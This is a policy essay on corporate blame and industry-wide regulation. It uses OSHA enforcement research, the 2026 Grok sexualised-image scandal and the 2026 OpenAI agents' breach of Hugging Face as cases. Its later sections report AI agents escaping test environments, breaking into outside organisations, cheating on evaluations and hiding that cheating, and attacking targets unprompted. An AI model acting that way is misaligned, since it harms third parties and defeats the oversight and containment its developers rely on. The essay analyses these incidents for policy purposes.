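Punishing one company can also change what its peers do, without any new law. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied press releases from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that inspects most American workplaces. In 2009 OSHA began sending press releases about serious violations to local newspapers and trade publications. According to Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the threshold for a press release was a fine of at least $40,000.

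The threshold created something close to an experiment, because a workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first got a press release. Johnson could therefore compare what happened at other workplaces after fines just above and just below it, and attribute the difference to the publicity.

Other workplaces complied much better after a press release, and their workers suffered fewer injuries. Johnson's school, the Duke Sanford School of Public Policy, puts the improvement in compliance at 73 per cent. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to achieve the same effect. His evidence suggests that employers were mainly worried about trouble from their own workers if their company looked as dangerous as the one in the newspaper.

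The study can measure compliance only at workplaces OSHA inspects, and a press release could affect which workplaces those are. Johnson's online appendix addresses this problem formally. The effect may also have weakened since the study. The American Economic Association notes that unions have lost power and local newspapers are struggling, so workers may be less likely to hear about a violation or act on it.

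The result supports enforcement, but it is hard to reconcile with the one-firm explanation. Other employers improved because they thought they could be next. If they had believed the publicised company was an exception, they would have had little reason to check their own machines. A prosecutor who wants to deter an industry should therefore stress how ordinary the offence was.

The employers could also look up what to fix, because OSHA was publicising violations of standards that already applied to everyone. Before Macondo, publicity about a company that had misread a negative-pressure test would have warned other drillers, but they would have had no federal standard to meet.

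### When to target the worst company

Suppose an industry has ten companies. Nine of them each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident in any year, and the tenth has a 5 per cent chance. The expected number of accidents is 0.14 a year (9 × 0.01 + 0.05), or about one every seven years. If enforcement makes the worst company as safe as the others, the number falls to 0.10. If a rule instead halves every company's risk, it falls to 0.07.

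The rule does better even though one company is five times as dangerous as any of the others, because the nine ordinary companies together produce most of the risk. Enforcement would do equally well if the worst company were 11 times as dangerous as an ordinary one. If the worst company's risk is *k* times an ordinary company's, the industry's total risk is (9 + *k*) times an ordinary company's. Enforcement reduces that multiple to 10 and the rule reduces it to (9 + *k*)/2, and these are equal when *k* is 11. The worst company then has an 11 per cent chance of an accident each year, and either remedy cuts the industry's expected number of accidents per year from 0.20 to 0.10.

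This calculation assumes that all accidents are equally bad, that enforcement fully reforms the worst company but does not change the others, and that the rule works equally well everywhere. It also leaves out the cost of each remedy. Different assumptions can change the answer.

| Case | Accidents a year with enforcement only | Accidents a year with the rule only |
|---|---|---|
| Worst company 5 times as risky as the others | 0.10 | 0.07 |
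| Worst company 11 times as risky | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Worst company 20 times as risky | 0.10 | 0.145 |
| 5 times as risky, but the rule cuts each risk by only a fifth | 0.10 | 0.112 |
| 5 times as risky, and the worst company ignores the rule | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| 5 times as risky, and enforcement scares each peer into cutting its risk by a third | 0.07 | 0.07 |

In the fifth row, one company hides its violations from inspectors. If it ignores the rule, the rule is hardly better than enforcement, although it still makes the other nine companies safer. The last row applies Johnson's finding to the example. If peers respond strongly enough to seeing one company punished, enforcement alone can work as well as the rule.

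Enforcement is usually more cost-effective than the rule. It imposes costs on one company and prevents 0.04 accidents a year, while the rule imposes costs on ten and prevents 0.07. If compliance costs each company about the same, enforcement prevents nearly six times as many accidents for the same money. An expensive rule that does little at most companies is hard to justify when regulators could deal with the dangerous one directly.

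But regulators have to know which company that is, and a single accident is weak evidence. In the original example, the worst company causes 0.05 of the expected 0.14 accidents, or about 36 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of the time, the company that had the accident would be one of the nine ordinary ones. Punishing it might be just, but wouldn't make the industry safer if it was already as careful as its peers. On average, a government that pursued whichever company had the latest accident would reduce the expected number of accidents only from 0.14 to about 0.126.

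Targeting one company works much better when regulators can identify it from its record before anyone dies, as they could with Massey, a real outlier. Enforcement is also the obvious choice when only one company is committing the offence, or when the company is breaking a rule that is already adequate.

The government can also do both. If enforcement cuts the worst company's risk to 1 per cent, the expected number of accidents is 0.10 a year, and a rule that then halves all ten risks lowers it to 0.05. If punishing the worst company caused the rule to fail, the industry would have about one extra accident every 20 years.

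## xAI and the Grok image scandal, 2026

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking the chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, owns X and makes Grok, which has its own account there. Users would ask it to put a woman in a bikini, and it would post the altered picture publicly.

xAI looked at least as easy to isolate as Massey had been. If blaming one company displaces rules for all, the scandal should have ended with a penalty for X and nothing for anyone else. So far the reverse has happened. The European Union (EU) has banned AI tools of this kind whoever makes them, while neither the EU nor Britain has fined X over the images.

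### What Grok produced

The requests multiplied on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times article, reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, up from about 312,000 in the nine days before. The newspaper conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition that included men and children and arrived at just over 3 million.

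The group's estimate for children, about 23,000 sexualised images, is less certain. The group found 101 such images in a random sample of 20,000 and scaled up. Sampling error alone could move the total by about a fifth either way, but even the low end is more than 18,000 images in 11 days. The group also counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, and not all of those would meet a legal definition of child sexual abuse material.

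On 8 January X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. The following week it said nobody could use the account to put real people in revealing clothing. Grok's separate app and website still let people make sexual images in private. Reuters later found that Grok would produce sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*.

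### How different xAI was

Other companies' tools could do the same thing. A week before Musk's post, *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) relayed a WIRED report that people were using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photos of clothed women into bikini pictures. Smaller firms had openly offered "nudify" services for years. *‘Nudify’ apps that use AI to undress women in photos are soaring* (Murphy, 2023) reported that 24 million people visited such websites in September 2023. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted more than 25,000 adverts for these tools on Meta's platforms in 2025.

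Grok differed by publishing the results on a large social network, free to the user. For comparison, Conger and colleagues note that one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real people) hosted 43,000 videos at its peak.

xAI also seems to have done unusually little to prevent misuse. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. None of its three reports mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

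The one-firm explanation therefore accounts well for the millions of images in January, but it does little to explain why anyone could make them at all.

Campaigners and researchers stressed how unusual Grok was. Rival developers apparently didn't say so publicly, unlike Rex Tillerson, who had said it about BP, and John Krafcik, who had said it about Uber. Google and OpenAI had an obvious reason to keep quiet, because WIRED had just reported the same misuse of their own products. *OpenAI and Google take steps to avoid abusive AI imagery*, a news summary, reports that both companies tightened their safeguards after the scandal, and that OpenAI fixed a weakness in ChatGPT that a security firm had found. Like the employers in Johnson's study of press releases, they may have worried that they would be next.

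Some legislators rejected from the start the idea that one company was to blame. On 13 January, eight US senators wrote to the heads of Alphabet, Meta, TikTok, Snap, Reddit and X. In the letter, the U.S. Senate's *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media* (2026), they described the misuse of chatbots on Reddit before they mentioned Grok, and asked all six companies for the same documents.

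### Action against the company

| Place | Action in 2026 | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Ofcom, the communications regulator, opens an investigation of X on 12 January | Evidence gathered; no provisional decision by October |
| European Union | European Commission opens an investigation of X in January | No decision by early December |
| France | Prosecutors widen a criminal inquiry in January and search X's Paris offices in February | Musk missed a hearing in April; prosecutors said they would continue |
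| Ireland | Data protection regulator opens an inquiry in February | Apparently still open |
| California | Attorney general opens an investigation on 14 January | Apparently still open |
| Canada | Privacy commissioner investigates | Found in June that Grok had broken privacy law |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines | Governments block Grok in January | Access restored within about three weeks |

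*Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of worldwide revenue under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It had already fined X €120 million in December 2025, but that fine was for misleading verification badges, opaque advertising and restricting researchers' access to data (Nairametrics, *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes*, 2026).

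Ofcom could investigate what Grok posted on X, where other users saw it. But in an October update, it said that gaps in how the Online Safety Act covers chatbots had kept it from investigating the creation of illegal images inside the separate Grok service. xAI, by then renamed SpaceXAI, had nevertheless agreed to block images of real people in revealing clothing on that service. It later stopped people in Britain from making or viewing pornography with the service's image generator. These concessions did not cover other companies' chatbots that fell into the same gaps, just as BP's promise to ignore the liability cap after the Macondo blowout did not cover other oil companies.

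Ofcom pursued other companies where it had the power. Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) mentions a fine for an AI nudification site that lacked proper age checks, and an investigation into another chatbot company, Novi, that began three days after the one into X.

xAI meanwhile tried to shift the blame to a user. In July it sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he had used Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, the company was at the same time facing lawsuits that argued the opposite. If the allegation is true, the man is plainly to blame. But his guilt wouldn't settle whether xAI should have built Grok to refuse him, just as Rafaela Vasquez's didn't settle whether Uber should have put her in the car alone.

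### How the European ban became law

The EU already had an unrelated bill under way to simplify the AI Act, its general law on AI. The Commission had proposed the bill, known as the digital omnibus, on 19 November 2025. It mostly delayed or eased companies' obligations. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* reports that a ban on sexual deepfakes was never meant to be part of it. The members of the European Parliament leading work on the bill left a ban out of their first draft, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*.

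Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, initiated the ban in Parliament. France and Spain pushed for it among the governments, and Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the whole package if it was left out. On 11 March the Commission confirmed that existing EU law did not prohibit AI systems capable of generating child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit deepfakes. Making or sharing such an image could be a crime, and X could be fined for failing to control its spread, but a company could lawfully offer the tool. This gap was about as easy to explain as the one in US law in 1937, when the FDA could seize a poisonous medicine only because it was mislabeled as an "elixir".

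Grok was clearly the reason for the ban's timing. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* reports that member states discussed the ban as the "Grok amendment". But the final text names no company, and no legislator seems to have argued that punishing X would be enough. In March the Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, and in June it gave final approval by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. Members were voting on the whole package both times, so the abstentions don't measure doubt about the ban.

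The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, nobody may put an AI system on the EU market for the purpose of creating such material, or without reasonable safety measures to prevent it, and nobody may use a system for that purpose. The safety requirement makes the ban industry-wide, because it covers general chatbots and image generators as well as nudify apps. Anyone who removes the safeguards from a freely available model becomes responsible for the modified version (Koever, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*). Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

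The ban may not cover most of the pictures that led to it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* describes the prohibited material as child sexual abuse material and depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of sexually explicit activities. Many of Grok's pictures showed adults in bikinis, including Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until January 2027.

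Enforcement of the EU ban has started slowly. On the first day, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, and Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed a regulator, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico. The European Commission did use the Digital Services Act that day to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudify apps on their services, according to its announcement, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

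Vergnolle questions whether adding new rules is better than vigorously enforcing the old ones. Republicans had made a similar argument about Massey and the mine inspectors, but Vergnolle makes it because she wants X to face serious consequences. She is right that the Digital Services Act already required X to assess what Grok might do. The Act is less useful against an obscure website that sells nude pictures directly to its customers, which the ban does cover. Still, her argument raises the possibility that reform could displace punishment, with a new law relieving the pressure to punish the company that prompted it. Investigations of this size often take longer than eleven months, so the lack of a decision is not good evidence that this has happened.

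The delay also limits the case as evidence about displacement. The ban passed while X was under investigation, so the expectation that X would be punished did not stop it. Nobody knows whether members would have been as determined if X had paid a record fine in February.

### Britain and the United States

In Britain the scandal mainly sped up existing plans. In 2025 Parliament had made it a crime to create intimate images of someone without their consent, including with AI, but ministers had not yet brought the offence into force. On 12 January 2026, the day Ofcom opened its investigation, they said they would bring it into force that week. They also promised again to ban nudify apps, a plan they had announced in December, before the surge of images on X.

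The main American law, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, also predated the scandal. It made publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, a federal crime and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. In January 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue the people who make or share such images. Senator Dick Durbin, its sponsor, criticised Grok when he asked the Senate to pass it. But the Senate had already passed an earlier version in 2024, which the House did not pass. In December 2026, Mejor Informado's *UE prohíbe deepfakes sexuales sin consentimiento y regula apps* reported that campaigners including Paris Hilton were still asking Congress for a federal law against generating these images.

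None of these American measures matches the EU's requirement that developers build in safeguards. Displacement doesn't explain this well, because the House had failed to act on the earlier bill before anyone could blame xAI, and the senators who wrote to six companies plainly didn't think the problem was confined to one.

### Why this rule was easy to pass

Hardly anybody will defend making sexual images of children, or of a colleague without her consent. The victims were identifiable, and some were powerful. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* describes a study by the non-profit AI Forensics that found more than 350 public figures in Grok's images, about a third of them political figures. Any legislator could appear in one of these images, whereas few have worked in a coal mine or on an oil rig.

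The ban also required little change from the largest developers. OpenAI and Google already blocked requests for nude or sexual images of people, although Koever notes that users can get around these blocks. A company with adequate safeguards can keep selling its image generator, so the ban does the most harm to businesses that few politicians want to protect. The governments that wanted the ban could also hold up a package that others wanted for different reasons.

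Rules on how developers build and test their most powerful models have fewer of these advantages. Many of the harms these rules are meant to prevent, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, have not happened, so there are no victims to testify. Compliance is also harder to check. An official can ask a chatbot to undress someone in a photo and look at the result, but testing whether a model could help with a weapon takes specialists, access to the model and some agreement about what counts as dangerous. The burden would fall on the leading developers themselves, possibly through delayed releases.

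The closest thing to such a rule in the Grok case is the duty to assess risks before adding a feature. The Commission is investigating whether X should have sent it a special report on Grok before adding the chatbot's functions to the platform. After almost a year, regulators still haven't decided whether X broke that duty. X seems to have treated Grok as outside its annual assessments, and a developer that tests its own models could similarly leave out the ones it would rather not test.

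The law that contained the ban also postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in policing, hiring and critical infrastructure. These requirements make companies manage risks before anyone is hurt, though they are not rules for frontier models as such. Their start date moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who led the bill through Parliament, told entrepreneurs during the debate that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act".

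## OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach, 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models ran as agents, able to take long series of actions on a computer without a person approving each one. Some of the agents got out of the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July and said the agents had been trying to cheat on the test, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*.

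The breach killed nobody, but it was substantial. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes the later testimony of Chris Painter, who runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. He said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, that roughly 700 helped compromise Hugging Face, and that the agents spent days trying to hide their cheating.

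The rules at stake covered how the leading developers build, test and contain their most capable models, a subject that the European ban prompted by Grok mostly left alone. Members of Congress were already working on bills about this. OpenAI could have become for AI what Massey was for coal, and for nine days it was the only developer publicly known to have had such a breach.

### The case against OpenAI

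Critics said OpenAI's own decisions led to the breach. Writing for Public Citizen, a consumer group, Branch (2026) argued in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that OpenAI had chosen to build a model with these abilities, set the goals and conditions of the test, and deliberately left off safeguards meant to contain it. The next day, 31 July, dozens of advocacy groups and academics made a similar argument in an open letter to Congress.

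Leaving off safeguards is understandable, since a developer that wants to know the worst a model can do has to remove the filters that would normally stop it. The failure of the closed environment and the delay in discovering the intrusion are harder to excuse. Branch points out that Hugging Face had repelled the intrusion before OpenAI discovered it.

On 10 September Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). The same day Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess its models. On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group sought a court order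 to keep the company and its agents out of other people's systems without permission, but did not ask for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious.

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing the next day. He said he had invited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who declined. Lamar McKay of BP, by contrast, had appeared before Congress.

Few of these critics limited their demands to OpenAI. Branch asked for mandatory testing before release, standard incident reports and a government power to intervene, all of which would apply to other developers. The open letter objected that private companies could run such tests without legally enforceable standards. Hawley's letter to Altman also mentioned "other incidents of AI models going rogue". Five days later, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, cited hacking by "rogue AI agent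 swarms" when they pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. The bill would set up a federal programme to assess advanced AI systems (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

At the hearing Hawley also suggested making developers liable for the damage their systems cause, saying, "If you break it, you pay for it." Such a law would apply to every developer, but mostly after something had gone wrong. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators to consider strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face breach probably wouldn't have qualified.

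The critics were campaigners, senators and a non-profit group, none of whom would have had to comply with a rule for AI developers. Rex Tillerson and John Krafcik, by contrast, ran rival companies when they criticised BP and Uber.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

On 30 July Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, disclosed that its own models had gained access to outside systems three times. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the systems belonged to real organisations and that the incidents went back to April, three months before the attack on Hugging Face. Meta disclosed an incident in August and Google disclosed one in September, by which time Anthropic had reported a fourth of its own.

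After Enron's bankruptcy, nearly seven months passed before WorldCom showed that another company had the same problem. OpenAI's critics could point to a second company, Anthropic, almost at once. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, responded to Anthropic's disclosure by demanding hearings and a vote on her bill covering all frontier developers. "We can't run AI safety on the honor system," she wrote. A week later, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said that continuing hacks by AI agents made his own bill more urgent (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

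Irregular, a contractor that tests AI models, was involved in both the Meta and Google incidents. Halliburton and Transocean had also worked for many of BP's rivals. A shared contractor makes it harder to treat any one developer as an exception, but it also suggests a narrower remedy than a law, because each developer could check the contractor's work or hire another one. A shared contractor also can't explain the whole pattern unless Irregular also contributed to the breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic.

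The British government's AI Security Institute provided another kind of evidence in late September, from a simulation in which it tested GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, with the company's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 29.2 per cent of runs, without being asked to. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face breach, was 6.3 per cent. A flaw in OpenAI's test environment therefore can't fully explain the breach, because its models behaved similarly in another organisation's environment. Both models are OpenAI's, however, so the results are not evidence about its rivals' models.

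On 30 September an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, was conducting an industry-wide investigation that included Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) adds that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the breach. The FTC therefore can't have widened an investigation of OpenAI in response to what its rivals later admitted.

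OpenAI may still have been more careless than the others. Its breach involved hundreds of agents, and it took about two months to notice another breach in Australia. Nobody can tell from the public record whether it was, because nobody outside the companies knows how many such tests each one runs, and a developer that has disclosed no incidents may be careful or may not have looked for them. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, worried that many incidents never become public.

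### How the companies explained themselves

OpenAI first described the breach as an "unprecedented cyber incident". The word "unprecedented" made the breach sound like a freak event, which became less convincing once Anthropic had admitted to incidents dating from April. By September OpenAI was emphasizing a broader cause. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, told the Associated Press that the breach was an important moment for AI safety and a warning about the risks of increasingly capable AI. This explanation applies to the whole industry, since every leading developer is making its models more capable. It is also convenient for OpenAI, which could otherwise expect more questions about its own test environment.

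Anthropic attributed its breaches to misconfigured evaluations. In Stone's terms, this is an inadvertent story, and a modest one, because someone set up the tests wrongly and can correct the mistake next time. At OpenAI, agents got through a barrier that was supposed to hold. Checking the configuration might have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but OpenAI needed a stronger barrier. Both cases can be described as AI agents escaping from a test, but a rule written for one could fail to address the other.

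No rival appears to have said publicly that it would have contained OpenAI's agents, and by the end of September, Anthropic, Meta and Google would all have had trouble making that claim. Some of the harshest criticism from inside the industry targeted more than one company. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety.

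Both companies also supported some regulation. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). In October both told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Their support could have been sincere, but the law also suited them, because they had already faced the embarrassment of disclosure and their competitors would now have to face it too. Chevron had made a similar offer after the Macondo blowout.

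### The breach in Australia

In June, a month before the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI agent collecting Australian health data got into three government websites. One was a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent took publicly accessible information and opened private files of general Medicare data. OpenAI noticed in August and told the government in September by emailing a low-level public inbox. According to OpenAI's own review, the agent didn't reach any patient records.

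Australian politicians treated a second breach by OpenAI as a reason to regulate every developer, though it might have strengthened the case that OpenAI was the problem, as the earlier fire at Aracoma did for Massey's critics. A parliamentary committee on AI had existed since August, before anyone in Canberra knew about the breach, so its members weren't confined to one company's conduct. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that they questioned OpenAI and Anthropic at the same hearing. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised and described new monitoring that lets staff stop a training run if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't.

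On 12 October the committee sent its early advice to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee wanted independent experts placed inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. Both main parties backed the letter. The committee's Labor chair and Liberal deputy chair signed it, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*.

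Although the government had ordered the separate review because of OpenAI, most of its 18 recommendations appear to be general rather than aimed at one company. Albanese accepted all of them on 10 November. They include a new regulator that can test models and impose penalties, and a possible new crime of failing to prevent an AI system from causing certain harms. Companies that report incidents promptly can expect some protection from penalties.

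Some of this is less firm than the announcement suggested. The recommendation on incident reports only asks the government to "consider" making them mandatory, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government also kept the review's findings secret, so outsiders can't judge how far OpenAI's conduct justified the recommendations. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, and ministers could weaken it before then.

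OpenAI will probably escape punishment. Albanese called the breach minor, and the federal police said they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics says the agent broke no current law. An unreported act can still be illegal, but if existing law didn't cover the breach, Australia would need a new law to punish the next one. Ministers seem to have agreed. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said criminal law had to account for what AI systems do.

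This case is close to the opposite of displacement, because one company was at fault, nobody expects to punish it, and the government has promised rules for all companies. Australia also has less to lose from such rules than the United States. The companies that would bear most of the cost are foreign, so fewer Australian legislators represent their employees.

### Two bills in Congress

Two of the main American bills reached the House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but work on both had begun before it. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is date-stamped 13 July. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft that Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had published on 4 June. The breach gave the sponsors a better argument for bills they had already written, as the elixir deaths did for Royal Copeland.

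| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Companies that offer others a system built with over $100 million of computing power and earn at least $500 million a year from it | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for bigger companies |
| Main duties | Keep the ability to shut the system down; report serious incidents within 15 days | Publish risk information and report serious incidents; bigger companies also need a published safety framework and audits |
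| Emergency power | Homeland Security can order limits on a system or a complete shutdown | The Commerce Department can suspend or restrict a model |
| Highest civil penalty | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order |

Lieu sponsored the Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would require a company to be able to cut off particular users or accounts, as well as carry out a full shutdown. The company could ask the department to reconsider an emergency order within 48 hours, but would have to obey it in the meantime.

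The bill might not have applied to the breach that its sponsors kept citing. It covers incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* concludes that the law would not cover the Hugging Face breach because it happened during an evaluation. That is probably the natural reading, but the bill says red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the agents had left the test once they were inside another company's servers.

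Another gap is that the bill covers only companies that offer a system to others and earn money from it, while one of the models was an internal prototype that OpenAI hadn't released. A court might decide that a prototype belongs to the same technology as the products on sale, but otherwise the law would not cover unreleased models, which are the ones developers know least about.

The FRONTIER Act fits the breach better because it covers models that a company uses only internally. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of requirements. Every developer above the computing threshold would have to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control, and publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks by the time it deployed the model. A developer with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development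 in three years would also need a safety framework and an annual audit. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and spending above $10 billion would have to keep a licensed outside organisation permanently checking its work.

OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach under this bill. An emergency order would have been harder to justify, because the Commerce Department would have had to find an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. The breach caused far less harm than those thresholds, though an official might have argued that agents capable of it could cause much more.

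Supporters from both parties used the breach as a reason to regulate every developer. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin says one of the country's most advanced systems had broken out of its developer's test that week, but she doesn't name OpenAI. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an earlier record, lists five co-sponsors. By mid-November the bill had 11, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

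### The White House accord and the states

The Trump administration preferred voluntary commitments to legislation. In June, the president had issued an executive order asking developers to let the government review their most advanced models before release, but compliance was voluntary. On 29 September, the day before Hawley's hearing, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a further agreement, which commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The Associated Press described it as an accord to "self-police". Trump called it morally binding, according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court.

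The accord covers six companies, so it doesn't assume that the problem lies with one firm. It could still reduce support for a statute, much as the green energy nudge reduced support for the carbon tax in the 2019 experiments. A legislator who is reluctant to regulate can now point to auditors and board committees, which place no burden on constituents. If anything has weakened pressure for a federal law since July, it is more likely the accord than anger at OpenAI. But the leading opponents of a law had made up their minds before the companies signed the accord.

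By June, California, New York and Illinois had already passed laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Trahan and Obernolte's June draft appears to borrow from those laws. In May, Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that a technology trade group had asked him to veto, and Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one.

In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February the White House told the leader of the state senate that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The breach happened five months later, so the administration could not have based its opposition on OpenAI's guilt.

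| Measure | Before OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Text dated 13 July | Introduced 23 July |
| FRONTIER Act | Draft published 4 June | Introduced 23 July; new outline 19 November |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill | Introduced in 2025 | Sponsors ask for a vote in September |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Passed by June | New York's takes effect 1 January 2027 |
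| Utah's bill | Failed after the White House objected in February | Fiefia plans to bring it back in 2027 |
| Voluntary federal arrangements | Executive order in June | Accord signed 29 September |

The breach looks less important in the table than it did in the headlines, because almost everything listed was under way before July. Industry-wide rules also already exist in the United States, at state level. A developer that wants customers in California and New York can't easily avoid both states' laws, so those laws may have much of the effect of a national one. Whether they survive depends partly on Congress.

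### Why there is still no federal law

In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). But on 2 December there was still no comprehensive federal legislation, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Congress has apparently passed no statute on frontier AI safety.

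President Trump is the most obvious obstacle. In September he dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax" and wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that developers could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would lose the United States its lead over China. Joni Ernst of Iowa said the same about the effect of a pause at Hawley's hearing. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, replied that a government as controlling as China's was unlikely to let AI agents operate unchecked.

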